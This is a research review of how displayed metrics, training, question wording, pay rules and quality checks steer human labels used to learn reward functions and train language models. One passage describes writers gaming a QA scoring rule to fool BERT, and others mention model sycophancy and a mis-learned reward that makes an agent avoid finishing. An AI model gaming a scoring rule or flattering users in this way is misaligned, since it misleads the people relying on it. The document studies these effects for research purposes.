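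Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues proposed the regret model in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* and found that it predicted people's unsteered choices better than partial return did. In a task that deducts 1 point per move, every two-move path that stops short of the goal has a partial return of −2, whether it heads towards the goal or away from it. Most people would presumably prefer a path that heads towards it. Partial return remains popular because it is simpler to learn with. To use regret, an algorithm has to estimate the best possible behaviour under every reward function it considers.

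### A number that nobody had to use

The first experiment used a delivery game on a grid. Players gained 50 points for reaching the destination and lost 50 for hitting a sheep, and either one ended the game. They lost 1 point for each move on ordinary road and 2 for each move on brick. A coin added 1 point and a roadblock took 1 away. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online labour marketplace, learned these rules by driving the vehicle themselves, and all of them saw both statistics as they practised.

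The workers then compared 35 to 50 pairs of short paths, answering the question "Which shows better behavior?" For 39 people, the screen showed each path's partial return, labeled "score". Another 43 saw each path's regret, labeled "opportunity cost", and the two totals used to calculate it. A control group of 42 saw neither statistic. Nobody told the workers to use the numbers.

The labels moved towards whichever statistic was on the screen (p < 0.01 for both). People who saw partial return chose the path with the higher one 75.3 percent of the time, compared with 48.6 percent in the control group. For regret, the share of labels that matched the statistic rose from 55.9 to 75.8 percent. Each group's labels best fitted the statistic it had seen. If the numbers had only taught people the rules of the game better, one group's labels should have fitted both statistics best.

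Unlike the Tetris trainers, who saw an uncertainty bar, these workers could not improve the number on their screen, because their choices did not change a path's score. They probably took the score as a hint about what the researchers meant by the vague phrase "better behavior". This fits Ridgway's argument about informational measures.

The p-values are probably too small, because the tests treat every label as independent although each person gave dozens. More seriously, the groups judged different mixes of pairs. The group sizes of 39, 43 and 42 cover only the first of two stages of label collection. The second added 25 people who saw partial return, 22 who saw regret and only 8 who saw neither. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reported the combined totals of 64, 65 and 50 in the first version of the paper, from January 2025.

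In the second-stage pairs, one path ended early, at the destination or at a sheep, while the other continued. These pairs are usually easy to judge, and partial return and regret tend to favour the same path. Labels for these pairs make up 46 percent of all labels from people who saw partial return and 41 percent from those who saw regret, but only 21 percent from the control group.

The match percentages probably cover both stages, since the researchers used as many labels for reward learning as the control group gave in the two stages combined. If, in the worst case, every label on an easy pair matched the statistic and the display had no effect on the rest, the match would have been about 65 percent for partial return and 67 percent for regret. The different mix could therefore explain more than half, but not all, of each increase.

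To test the learned rewards, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues divided each group's labels into training sets of various sizes and fitted a reward function to each set. They then worked out the best behaviour under each function and scored it by the game's real rules, where 0 was random driving, 1 was perfect driving and anything above 0.9 counted as near-optimal. Labels given with partial return on the screen led to near-optimal driving more often than the control group's labels at every training-set size except the largest, where the two were equal. Labels given with regret on the screen produced similar results. The researchers judged these differences from graphs, without a significance test.

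### Training people to follow a statistic

The displayed numbers came from the game's true reward function. Nobody has this function in a real project, and a team that had it would not need labels. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues therefore call the display a proof of concept, and they turned to methods that a real project could use.

In the training experiment, 10 people learned to calculate partial return, 10 learned to calculate regret, and 10 in a control group learned only the game. The people who learned a statistic practised on 18 pairs, received feedback on 12 of them, and were warned against using the other statistic. Everyone then judged 50 pairs, with the numbers no longer on the screen. Each group judged the same 500 pairs, which avoids the main weakness of the display experiment.

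After people were trained in partial return, their labels matched it 75.5 percent of the time, compared with 53.7 percent in the control group. For regret, the match rose from 68.8 to 75.4 percent. Both increases were significant (p < 0.01). Training may not fully explain them, because the question also changed. People who had learned partial return were asked which path had the highest "score so far", while the control group was asked which path they preferred.

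Labels from people trained in regret produced better rewards than the control group's. Labels from people trained in partial return fit the partial return model much more closely than the control group's did, but the algorithm that assumed this model learned worse rewards from the trained group's labels.

In an appendix, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute the poor results to a limit of partial return. When two paths are equally long, comparing their partial returns can't reveal whether the same amount has been added to every reward. Suppose every move really loses 1 point, but the algorithm has learned rewards that are 2 points too high, so it scores each move as gaining 1. The total for every three-move path is then 6 points too high. The difference between any two such paths is unchanged, so the algorithm predicts the same choices, and no number of labels on three-move paths can correct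 the error.

The mistake ruins the agent's behaviour, because an agent that earns a point per move earns more by never finishing. The researchers' software multiplied each successive reward by a further 0.999, so driving forever is worth 1 / (1 − 0.999) = 1,000 points, compared with about 50 for reaching the destination.

Pairs in which one path ends early can expose the error. A path that reaches the destination in one move gains only 2 points from the error, while a three-move path gains 6, so the error changes the difference between them. The researchers picked such pairs by hand for the display experiment. For the training experiment, they mostly used random moves, and a path ended early in only 72 of the 500 pairs.

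To test the explanation, the researchers added 50 pairs in which one path reached the destination early, and computed their labels from the true rewards. Learning with partial return then produced near-optimal driving more often from every group's labels. The results for regret hardly changed, which suggests that partial return improved because the added pairs were of the missing kind, not just because there were 50 more correct labels.

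This cannot fully explain why the people who had learned partial return did worse than the control group, because both groups judged the same pairs. Part of the answer may be that a mistaken assumption can help the algorithm. If people follow regret but the algorithm assumes partial return, it learns each move's advantage as if it were the reward. The best move gets 0 and every other move gets less, so an agent that maximises this "reward" drives well and may still go to the goal even if it is wrong about the value of coins.

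Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest this is why labels from people trained in regret also worked well with the partial-return algorithm, but they did not test the explanation. The same mechanism could have helped the control group, whose labels already matched regret 69 percent of the time. If so, teaching people partial return would have removed a useful error.

### A new task, and a different question

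A real project would have to train people on one task and collect their labels on another, where nobody knows the true reward function. The researchers tried this with 10 new people per group, who learned a statistic in the delivery game and then judged paths in a space game with different rewards. Training in partial return made labels in the space game match partial return better, but training in regret made no difference to how well labels matched regret.

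The researchers suspect that learning regret and then a second game tired people out. People in the regret group found it harder to focus than those who had learned partial return, and rated themselves as worse at working out their statistic (p < 0.05 for both). But they rated the difficulty of focusing at only 2.4 on a scale from 1 (very easy) to 7 (very difficult), so tiredness is not a very convincing explanation. Labels from the control group already matched regret 73 percent of the time, which left less room for improvement.

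The last intervention changed only the question. Each group of nine people answered "Which path do you prefer?", "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" The question about outcomes moved labels towards partial return (p < 0.05). The question about decision-making had no significant effect on how well labels matched regret.

A follow-up experiment added tunnels that moved the vehicle to a random place. Regret then differs from a third statistic, the change in expected return, because that statistic also counts luck. A winning lottery ticket, for example, improves the buyer's prospects even though buying it was a poor decision. The question "Which path do you prefer to start with?" was intended to move labels towards the change in expected return. It did not do so significantly, but it did significantly improve the regret model's fit to the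 labels. Rewording a question may therefore change the labels in unintended ways.

The table gives the percentage of labels that matched each statistic. The last column gives the researchers' judgment, based on their graphs, of how the learned rewards compared with the control group's.

| Intervention | Target statistic | Control group | Steered group | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number on the screen | Partial return | 48.6 | 75.3 | Better |
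| Number on the screen | Regret | 55.9 | 75.8 | Better |
| Training | Partial return | 53.7 | 75.5 | Worse |
| Training | Regret | 68.8 | 75.4 | Better |
| Training, then a new game | Partial return | 60.0 | 86.3 | Better |
| Training, then a new game | Regret | 72.9 | 72.6 | Better |
| Question | Partial return | 54.8 | 65.2 | Better |
| Question | Regret | 69.9 | 68.7 | Better |
| Question, with tunnels | Change in expected return | 67.8 | 69.4 | Better |
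| Question, with tunnels | Regret | 65.9 | 61.2 | Mixed |

### Conformity and the quality of the reward

Judging by the table, more predictable labels are weak evidence of a better reward model, although a team trying one of these interventions could easily check for them. Training in partial return produced one of the largest gains in conformity and the only clearly worse reward. In two other comparisons, the reward improved although conformity to regret did not.

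Some of these improvements may be chance, since most groups had only 9 or 10 people. The researchers also replaced anyone who failed a comprehension or attention test, including 33 of 60 people in the first question experiment. But the problem with partial return does not depend on the sample, because if all the paths were three moves long, no number of perfectly consistent labels could correct the mistaken reward per move. A team should therefore test both how well the preference model fits the labels and what behaviour the reward produces.

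Another limitation of the display experiment is that its numbers were correct. People who followed the score were copying the true answer, so it is not surprising that the algorithm learned more from them. A real project could display only an estimate, perhaps from its current reward model. If annotators followed an estimate as readily as these workers followed the score, their labels would tend to reinforce the model's existing mistakes.

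These interventions may be less useful to chatbot developers, who mostly collect judgments of single answers. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues point out that the preference models largely coincide for such judgments, and they expect steering to be more useful for training language models on longer tasks.

### Whether feedback can be free of influence

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues defend steering people's labels on the grounds that every interface influences feedback, so designers should choose the influence deliberately. Even their plainest question, "Which path do you prefer?", led people to answer in a way that was closer to regret. They also distinguish a person's goals from how the person expresses them, and say they try to change only the expression.

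Two papers draw on survey research to examine RLHF. In *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?*, D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026) treat RLHF as partly a form of survey and note that developers already tell annotators in advance how to interpret "good" behaviour, then filter out or merge their disagreements. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point to decades of evidence that people often form a preference only when asked for it. For example, people choose differently when they read about a 90 percent survival rate than about a 10 percent mortality rate.

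Just telling people what their answers will be used for can change those answers. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023), in *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, asked people to accept or reject another player's proposed split of $10. If they rejected it, neither player got anything. A webcam icon and the words "Offer used to train AI" reminded 110 participants that an AI would learn from their choices. They rejected more offers of $1 to $3 than the 103 people in the control group did (p = 0.01), but treated fairer offers about the same. However, rejecting a $3 offer cost less than a cent on average, because the bonus was 5 percent of the earnings from one randomly chosen round out of 24.

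The effect recurred across the five experiments in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024), even when participants could not benefit from the AI's training. It also persisted when they played again after learning that the AI would no longer use their choices. Their motives are less clear. In a WashU news article, *Humans change their own behavior when training AI* (2024), Kool suggests that participants may just have followed a natural tendency to reject unfair offers, without thinking about the consequences for the AI. Three later experiments, in *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025), also suggest that people relied on intuition.

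The reminder was not a metric, so these studies don't measure how people respond to a number. They do support the claim that context changes feedback, but it is less clear that the change made the feedback worse. If developers want to know how an AI should divide money, the answers people give when they know they are teaching one may be more relevant.

### What steering can hide

Some influences are still less acceptable than others. After the training experiment, the researchers asked people how often they had agreed with the rule they had learned, on a scale from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed). The average was 6.3 for regret but only 4.2 for partial return. The people who learned partial return had evidently labelled some paths as better without believing it, and their disagreement can't be detected from the labels.

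The best defence of such labels is that annotators are honestly reporting which path has scored more so far, a narrower question than which path is better. An algorithm that interprets the labels this way can learn from them just as well. This works in the delivery game because the researchers had set the points and taught them to everyone. In most real tasks, people's goals do not come with a list of points, so a designer who wants annotators to compare scores has to decide what counts towards the score and may leave out something people care about.

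Whether this matters depends on why a project wants people's judgments. Coyne describes three roles that annotators can have. If they only extend the designers' standards to new cases, steering is an ordinary instruction, and designers may overrule any label they dislike. If their judgments are meant to be independent evidence, a display that pulls everyone towards the same answer makes them less independent. If annotators represent the public and have some authority to decide how a system behaves, steering takes away some of that authority. The participants in the delivery game were extending the researchers' standards, so the experiments could not show whether steering hides people's own values.

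The usual quality checks might not reveal the statistic's influence either. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend testing whether annotators give the same answer when a question returns later or in different words. They warn that such tests cannot detect someone who consistently judges the wrong thing, such as an annotator who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative". An annotator who always follows a displayed score would also be consistent, and so would pass.

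Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest that a project could collect several sets of labels, each under a different preference model. Labels based on partial return would show that people would rather win a lottery than lose it, and labels based on regret would show that they think buying a ticket is a bad decision. With another set from people nobody had steered, the project could also find where steering had changed labelers' answers.

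## Contributors paid for fooling a model or for agreeing with each other

Some researchers have tied people's pay to a proxy metric instead of just displaying it. Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021), in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, paid people a bonus for every question a language model answered wrongly. Gao, Mao and colleagues (2014), in *Trick or Treat*, paid people according to how their reports compared with other people's. Neither group trained a reward model, so their results show how contributors respond to a metric that affects their pay, but only suggest how those responses would affect a learned reward.

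People paid to fool a model wrote different questions, and models trained on those questions usually did worse on ordinary tests. People whose pay depended on how they compared with others were far less honest than people paid a flat rate.

### Writing questions to fool a model

In adversarial data collection, people write questions for a model to get wrong, and the model answers them as they work. Researchers hope that a model will learn more from questions it gets wrong than from ones it can already answer, so they use fooling the model as a proxy for how useful a question will be in training. The proxy is imperfect because a model's answer can also be counted as wrong when the question is confusing or the wrong answer is marked as correct.

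The experiment by Kaushik and colleagues involved 984 online workers, 741 of whom wrote questions. Each writer read the first 100 words of a Wikipedia article, wrote five questions about it and highlighted the answers in the text. The researchers randomly assigned writers to compete against one of two language models of the time, BERT or ELECTRA, or to write without a model. Everyone earned $0.75 per passage. Those who faced a model also earned $0.15 for each question it got wrong, so they could double their pay. The control group had neither an opponent nor a bonus, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the money from the effect of watching a model answer.

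Another group of workers checked about 20 percent of the questions. If at least 20 percent of a writer's checked questions were invalid, the researchers discarded everything that person had written. The bonus depended only on the model's answer.

Writers who faced BERT asked different kinds of questions from the control group. In samples of 1,130 questions, they wrote fewer that began with "when" (103 against 148) or "who" (182 against 220), and more that began with "what" (492 against 416). Kaushik and colleagues suggest that writers noticed BERT was good at dates and people, and stopped asking about them. In samples of 100, 18 questions from writers who faced BERT required numerical reasoning, compared with 7 from the control group, although writers who faced ELECTRA showed no such increase. A few people wrote puzzles about the numbers in a passage, despite instructions not to ask about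 the passage's structure.

These are mostly changes in how often contributors write each kind of question. A question about a quantity is as legitimate as one about a date, but a model trained on the results gets a smaller share of date questions in training than in ordinary use.

### Exploiting the scoring rule

The software judged the model's answers by how many words they shared with the answer the writer had highlighted:

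score = 2 × shared words / total words in both answers

The model's answer counted as wrong if it scored below 40 percent. Suppose the model answers with three words, all of them in the answer the writer highlighted. If the highlighted answer has 7 words, the score is 6/10, or 60 percent, and the model wins. If it has 13 words, the score is 6/16, or 37.5 percent, and the writer earns a bonus. A writer can therefore beat the model by highlighting a longer answer, without asking a harder question.

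Romero Diaz, Anioł and Culnan (2022) describe doing something similar in *Collecting high-quality adversarial data for machine reading comprehension tasks*. They wrote 100 questions for a competition that used the same scoring rule. They noticed that the model tended to give short answers, so they began asking for "full" ones, such as the full location of a television show's plot. Questions that needed long answers often fooled it. They concluded that many of their successful questions were unnatural and probably of little use in real applications, and suggested that the software also score how natural a question is.

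The rule also marked some of the model's wrong answers as correct. When the correct answer was a sequel to *Tinker Tailor Soldier Spy*, the model named the original film and still passed, because the two answers shared enough words. The three writers counted ten such cases among their 100 questions. A writer paid by this rule has a reason to avoid such questions, even though they expose real errors.

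### What the trained models learned

To test the questions as training data, Kaushik and colleagues built three training sets of about 11,300 questions each, using only passages on which at least one question had fooled BERT. The first set contained only questions that had fooled BERT. The second was a random sample of all the questions people had written to try to fool it, whether or not they succeeded. The third contained questions from the control group.

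The table gives the average percentage of answers that exactly matched the correct one. The adversarial tests are three sets from earlier research, and the varied tests are 12 public sets on subjects such as biomedicine, news and trivia.

| Model trained | Tests | Only questions that fooled BERT | All questions written against BERT | Control group's questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Adversarial | 16.9 | 19.5 | 17.7 |
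| BERT | Varied | 23.4 | 30.2 | 33.2 |
| RoBERTa | Adversarial | 32.8 | 33.5 | 24.3 |
| RoBERTa | Varied | 38.0 | 42.6 | 43.9 |
| ELECTRA | Adversarial | 20.6 | 24.0 | 20.6 |
| ELECTRA | Varied | 29.5 | 34.5 | 35.9 |

Models trained on questions written to fool BERT generally did better on other adversarial questions, and worse on varied ones, than models trained on the control group's questions. One exception among the varied tests was DROP, which requires numerical reasoning and was also collected adversarially. RoBERTa scored 38.1 percent on DROP after training on the random sample of adversarial questions, and 24.4 percent after training on the control group's.

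The bonus could affect the random sample only by changing how people wrote. Compared with the control group's questions, this sample lowered the average on the varied tests by 1 to 3 points. Keeping only the successful questions lowered it by a further 5 to 7 points. Most of the damage therefore came from selecting data by the metric rather than from people's efforts to raise it. Mixing the random sample with 23,100 existing questions cut the remaining gap by more than 40 percent for BERT and RoBERTa.

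### Studies that found adversarial questions useful

Later studies were more favourable. In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (Wallace, Williams and colleagues, 2021), people wrote sentences that either followed from a paragraph or did not, and a model had to classify each one. Some people wrote without a model, some faced the same model throughout, and others faced one that the researchers retrained after every round. Collection ran for 20 rounds, with 550 new sentences per method in each round.

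After four rounds, the sentences written without a model still produced the best results. After 20 rounds, the sentences written against the retrained model led to 26 percent fewer errors than those written without one (p < 0.01), at about twice the cost per sentence. The test used about 1,000 sentences that experts wrote about the same ten paragraphs. On two tests with other texts, all the methods did about equally well, so this benefit does not contradict the losses that Kaushik and colleagues found on unfamiliar material.

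Bartolo, Thrush and colleagues (2021) got the opposite result on unfamiliar material. In *Models in the Loop*, they also randomly assigned writers to produce adversarial or ordinary questions, then trained ELECTRA on 2,000 questions from each group. On tests from the public collection that Kaushik and colleagues used, ELECTRA's average word-overlap score was 58.8 when trained on adversarial questions and 52.0 when trained on ordinary ones.

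Quality checks may explain part of the disagreement. In both later studies, at least three people checked every example, and writers received a bonus only if the checkers confirmed that the model was wrong. In the experiment by Kaushik and colleagues, a writer who highlighted a wrong answer could earn the bonus when the model gave the right one, so these errors would be concentrated among the questions that seemed to fool the model. BERT failed on about 13,600 of the roughly 50,000 questions written to fool it. If writers highlighted wrong answers for 5 percent of the 50,000, and BERT almost never gave the same wrong answer, about 18 percent of its apparent failures would be the writers' errors.

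The studies also differed in which questions they kept. Both Wallace and colleagues and Bartolo and colleagues trained on all the valid examples people wrote, whether or not they fooled the model. Bartolo and colleagues had people write against a much stronger model, and fewer than 2 percent of the questions (around 40 out of 2,000) were valid and fooled it. Any benefit must have come mainly from questions people wrote while trying and failing to fool it. This fits the earlier finding that the random sample was better training data than the successful questions alone.

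Neither difference fully explains the disagreement, because the random sample still did slightly worse than the control group's questions. The amount of data doesn't seem to explain it either. Bartolo and colleagues suggest that adversarial questions help most when there are few of them, but Wallace and colleagues found that they helped only after many rounds. No study has varied the checks, the opponent and the amount of data separately.

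To test what happens when writers get much better at fooling the model, Bartolo and colleagues also gave some of them software that suggested questions and answers the model was likely to fail on. The share of questions that were valid and fooled the model rose from 1.9 to about 9.5 percent. The average score on the varied tests fell from 58.8 to about 55, while scores on the hardest adversarial tests rose. Each condition produced only one set of 2,000 questions, so a difference of a few points could be chance, but the fivefold increase in successful questions brought no visible improvement on the varied tests.

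### Paying people to agree

Projects often have nothing to check an opinion against, as they do when a question is about a passage. Peer prediction, a family of payment rules for such cases, pays people according to how their reports relate to those of others who judged the same thing. The designer sets the payments so that each person earns the most by being honest, provided everyone else is honest.

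Gao and colleagues tested this with a story about Halloween. A group of children visits a house of type A or type B, with equal probability. Type A gives out M&M's 20 percent of the time and gummy bears otherwise, while type B gives out M&M's 70 percent of the time. Each child secretly receives one sweet and tells a clown which kind it was. The clown can't check, and compares the report with that of another child chosen at random. The first payment rule was:

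| | Other child reports M&M's | Other child reports gummy bears |
|---|---|---|
| Child reports M&M's | $1.50 | $0.10 |
| Child reports gummy bears | $0.30 | $1.20 |

Suppose a child receives M&M's. The house is then probably type B, and another child there has a 58.9 percent chance of having received M&M's too. If the other child is honest, the expected payment for an honest report is

0.589 × 1.50 + 0.411 × 0.10 = $0.92,

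while a lie would earn

0.589 × 0.30 + 0.411 × 1.20 = $0.67.

A child with gummy bears can expect to earn $0.90 by telling the truth and $0.57 by lying. Honest children earn $0.91 on average. No child gains by lying if the others are honest, so honesty is an equilibrium.

But there are other equilibria besides honesty. If everyone always reports M&M's, they each earn $1.50, and a child who honestly reports gummy bears gets only $0.30. If everyone always reports gummy bears, they each earn $1.20. These equilibria are uninformative. The reports no longer depend on what anyone received, so the clown learns nothing about the house.

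### Five ways of paying

The researchers recruited 3,533 people for a pilot and the main experiment, and 1,988 played in the main one. Players stayed in the same group for 20 or 30 rounds and could not talk, but their screens showed a summary of what the others had reported in earlier rounds. Everyone received $1.00 plus their average payment from the game.

| Payment rule | Group size | Pay if all give the same answer | Pay if all are honest | Most common stable outcome | Groups that ended honest |
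|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3 | $1.50 or $1.20 | $0.91 | All report M&M's (46%) | About 5% |
| Equal pay for either match | 3 | $1.50 | $0.98 | All report gummy bears (36%) | Under 4% |
| Unanimity unstable | 4 | $0.80 | $0.90 | Random answers (11%) | None |
| Unanimity poorly paid | 4 | $0.15 | $0.50 | All report M&M's (under 2%) | None |
| Flat rate | 1 | $0.90 | $0.90 | Does not apply | Does not apply |

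Under the original rule, a third of the players always reported M&M's, and another third switched to doing so during the game. About 15 percent were honest throughout. The second rule paid the same for matching on either sweet, which the researchers hoped would make it harder for players to settle on one. But gummy bears were slightly more common, and players used that to coordinate.

The next two rules compared each player's report with those of all three other players. Under the first, a player in a unanimous group could earn more by switching, so unanimity was unstable. Under the second, unanimity paid very little. Both rules largely stopped groups from settling on a single answer, but they did not make players honest. Under the first, more than half the players used a strategy close to random guessing, and only 20 percent were honest throughout. Under the second, 16 percent were honest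 throughout.

Under the flat rate, two-thirds of people were honest in every round, although they had nothing to gain. Gao and colleagues suggest that honesty was the easiest choice, and that the other payment rules prompted people to look for a better option.

The comparison overstates how well flat pay would work for real labelling. The players already knew which sweet they had, so an honest report took no effort. An annotator who has to read two long answers can save time by guessing, and a flat rate doesn't discourage that. The instructions also presented misreporting as acceptable. Players on the flat rate played alone and saw nobody else's reports, so the display may account for some of the difference in honesty.

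Shnayder, Frongillo and Parkes (2016), in *Measuring Performance Of Peer Prediction Mechanisms Using Replicator Dynamics*, cite a more promising 2014 study by Faltings, Pu and Tran, in which simple payments encouraged effort and workers did not seem to coordinate. They suggest that workers found it harder to coordinate because they could choose among many possible answers. Agreement checks on people who label data for language models may likewise be riskier when there are only two options.

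### Rules that make unanimity worthless

Newer payment rules use several tasks at once. Dasgupta and Ghosh proposed one in 2013 that pays two people for how often they agree on the same task, minus how often their answers match on different tasks. If everyone always reports M&M's, answers match 100 percent of the time in both cases, and the payment is 1 − 1 = 0. Honest players in the Halloween game would match 63 percent of the time at the same house and 50.5 percent at different houses, so they would earn 0.63 − 0.505 = 0.125 on average, more than if they all reported M&M's every time.

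A later version, correlated agreement, handles more than two possible answers. It rewards any pair of answers that occurs together more often than it would by chance, so two graders who give neighbouring marks to the same essay may both earn something.

Shnayder and colleagues compared such rules in simulations based on 325,523 peer assessments by students in online courses. The simulated graders gradually moved to whichever strategy paid more. Under the older rules, they often ended up giving uninformative answers even when many started out honest. Correlated agreement led to honesty from a much wider range of starting points. The simulations treated the students' marks as honest opinions, and the researchers note that the results still need testing with real people.

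These rules usually guarantee only that honesty gives the highest average score, which is not enough if pay depends on passing a threshold. Suppose honest work scores 0 or 2 with equal probability, while a dishonest strategy always scores 0.9. Honesty has the higher average, but if everyone above 0.8 gets a bonus, the dishonest worker always gets it and the honest worker gets it only half the time. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (Zhang, Pennock and colleagues, 2025) found that no existing rule avoids this problem without strong assumptions. It presents a rule for questions with two possible answers under which honesty gives at least as good a chance of passing any threshold as dishonesty does.

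*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) applies peer prediction to language models. It scores an answer by how much it helps an expert model predict the other participants' answers. If all the participants give the same fixed answer, the expert can already predict it, so no answer helps and every score is zero. The paper proves that honesty is an equilibrium, but the Halloween game showed that people may not choose the honest equilibrium when others exist.

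### Evidence from India

Field experiments have found that peer prediction can make people more honest when they have a reason to lie. *Paying for the Truth* (Roth and Rigol, 2016) asked Indian farmers for reports about their neighbours that would help determine who won cash prizes. Without payments for accuracy, farmers lied in favour of family and friends. Peer prediction improved their reports about as much as payments based on checking the facts later did.

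*Targeting High Ability Entrepreneurs Using Community Information* (Hussam, Rigol and Roth, 2022) studied 1,345 small business owners in the city of Amravati. The owners ranked themselves and about four neighbours on measures such as income, assets and expected profits. When the rankings could affect who received a $100 grant, their correlation with the truth was about a third lower. Some groups earned extra money under a peer prediction rule called the Robust Bayesian Truth Serum, which also asks people to predict how others will answer. The payments made reports about neighbours substantially more accurate but did little to improve owners' reports about themselves.

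The business owners never learned how the rule worked. Hussam and colleagues told them only that people who reported what they truly believed would earn about 100 rupees more on average, roughly two-thirds of a day's wage. The improvement may have come from that assurance, or from having to think about other people's answers, rather than from the formula. The owners also answered behind screens and had little chance to learn from their payments, whereas the Halloween players saw the full payment table and each other's reports for at least 20 rounds. Hussam and colleagues acknowledge that people might behave differently once they had learned from experience what the rule rewards.

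## Annotators of language models checked by test questions, agreement and time

A company that pays people to compare a language model's answers can see which answer each person chose, but not whether they read both, so it has to check their work indirectly. Companies and researchers compare annotators' labels with other people's, slip in questions with known answers, and limit the time for each task. Some of these checks decide who earns a bonus or keeps the job. There is far less evidence about how annotators react to the checks, and almost none about how those reactions affect a trained model.

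### Human labels in 2026

People still do a great deal of this work. Cox (2026) reports in *Inside ‘Project Lily’* that OpenAI is hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations. The contractors pick a task from a dashboard, read the user's prompt, summarise what they think the user wants, and rate and critique several replies. Among other things, they are training ChatGPT to be less sycophantic, meaning less eager to flatter and agree with users. Anthropic confirmed to Cox that it also uses human review to improve its models.

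Someone who works with raters at GlobalLogic, a Google contractor, estimated in The Nation (2025) that Google may rely on as many as 12,000 AI workers at seven to ten contractors. The workforce behind ChatGPT and Gemini includes underemployed writers, professionals facing layoffs and recent graduates with advanced degrees, according to Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026).

Language models now do some of the grading too. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) describe how GPT-4o rated newly generated pairs of answers for Tulu 3, a family of publicly available models. A later training stage used rewards that software could verify and no new preference labels. They write that model judges do a growing share of preference collection, but there seems to be no public figure for how much of it people still do at the largest laboratories.

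Researchers also use human labels to check whether automated graders can be trusted. *PlaylistEval* (2026) and *Play Favorites* (2025) collected human ratings to study models that act as judges.

### What annotators are measured on

According to its 2022 paper on InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT, OpenAI screened applicants partly by how often their labels matched the researchers' own, with a rough minimum of 75 percent. The threshold helped OpenAI decide whom to hire for one project and does not show what laboratories require in 2026.

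Agreement is hard to interpret because careful people often disagree. In *Play Favorites*, annotators rating the completeness of answers agreed 67 percent of the time. Their Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.47, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Coyne describes three roles for annotators, and the right check depends on the role. Comparing annotators' labels with the designers' suits annotators who apply the designers' standards, and comparing them with each other's suits annotators who answer questions that have a right answer. Neither check suits annotators who represent the public, because their disagreements are part of what the project is meant to record.

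A golden question, or attention check, is a test item with a known answer that designers mix into an annotator's work. In *PlaylistEval*, one item in ten was a trivial golden question, and the researchers planned to discard all the ratings of any worker who failed one. The workers passed all 40 checks. For *Play Favorites*, the researchers wrote deliberately bad answers, removed annotators who repeatedly failed to give these answers low ratings, and had other people redo the work.

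*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes the largest of these projects, the Community Alignment dataset. During training, 9.4 percent of annotators' tasks were attention tests, and a queue could move on to the main collection only after annotators had passed at least 85 percent of the tests in it. The researchers mostly responded to poor work with extra guidance, but removed more than 350 annotators who failed several checks. In the main phase, they asked for a written reason for 28 percent of the labels.

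Annotators also often work against a clock. One rater who worked on Google's Gemini through GlobalLogic told the Guardian that her timer for each task had shrunk from 30 minutes to 15. In that time she had to read, fact-check and rate about 500 words per response, sometimes more. The blog post *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)* (2025) quotes her account.

Of these measures, only the timer is clearly a displayed metric, since it runs on screen while the annotator works. A running score on golden questions would reveal which questions are tests, so designers have to hide it, although annotators may know that tests exist. Agreement between annotators usually can't be measured until several of them have labelled the same item.

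Many workers may not know how their employer scores them. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report on US data workers by the Communications Workers of America union, lists unclear evaluation metrics and time pressure under lack of control over work. It also covers loss of access to work, which is probably the main way a hidden score affects pay. Google's raters earn $16 to $21 an hour, according to Futurism's *AI Grunt Work*. A worker paid by the hour earns nothing extra for a high score but loses that income if a low score ends the job.

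### A bonus for passing hidden tests

Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, analyse how a company could pay for careful work that it cannot observe. They give each annotator a hidden commitment level, θ. In one version of the model, the annotator judges a question carefully with probability θ and otherwise picks one of the two answers at random. If a careful person would give the expected answer with probability p, then

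P(expected answer) = θ × p + (1 − θ) × 1/2.

With p = 0.99, an annotator who is careful with every question gives the expected answer 99 percent of the time. One who is careful with 80 percent of questions gives it 89 percent of the time, and one who always guesses gives it 50 percent of the time. The company estimates each annotator's θ from n golden questions. It pays everyone a base amount, plus a bonus if their estimate passes a threshold.

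If an annotator's commitment stays fixed above the threshold, the chance of failing this test through bad luck falls exponentially as the number of golden questions, n, grows. But an annotator who is almost certain to pass can save effort by being a little less careful. More questions make the estimate more precise, so the annotator can work closer to the threshold, where they can still miss the bonus through bad luck.

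Liu and colleagues first work this out for a case in which each test answer gets a score that varies around θ, following a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. If the threshold is τ and the bonus is W, a small increase in θ raises the annotator's expected pay at a rate of

W × √(n / 2π) × exp(−n(θ − τ)² / 2).

The annotator becomes more careful until this rate no longer justifies the extra effort. Suppose the bonus is worth just enough to them to justify the effort of raising θ by 1. With 100 golden questions, they stay 0.17 above the threshold and fail 4.8 percent of the time. With 400 questions, the same margin would reduce failures to 0.04 percent, but an annotator who wants to save effort cuts the margin to 0.10 and fails 2.1 percent of the time.

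For large n, the margin shrinks roughly as √(log n / n). At that distance from the threshold, the height of the normal curve is proportional to 1/√n. The area of the tail beyond it, which is the chance of failing, is smaller by a further factor of about √(log n). The chance of failing therefore falls only as

1/√(n log n).

The company can raise the threshold to keep commitment at the level it wants, but the margin is just as narrow.

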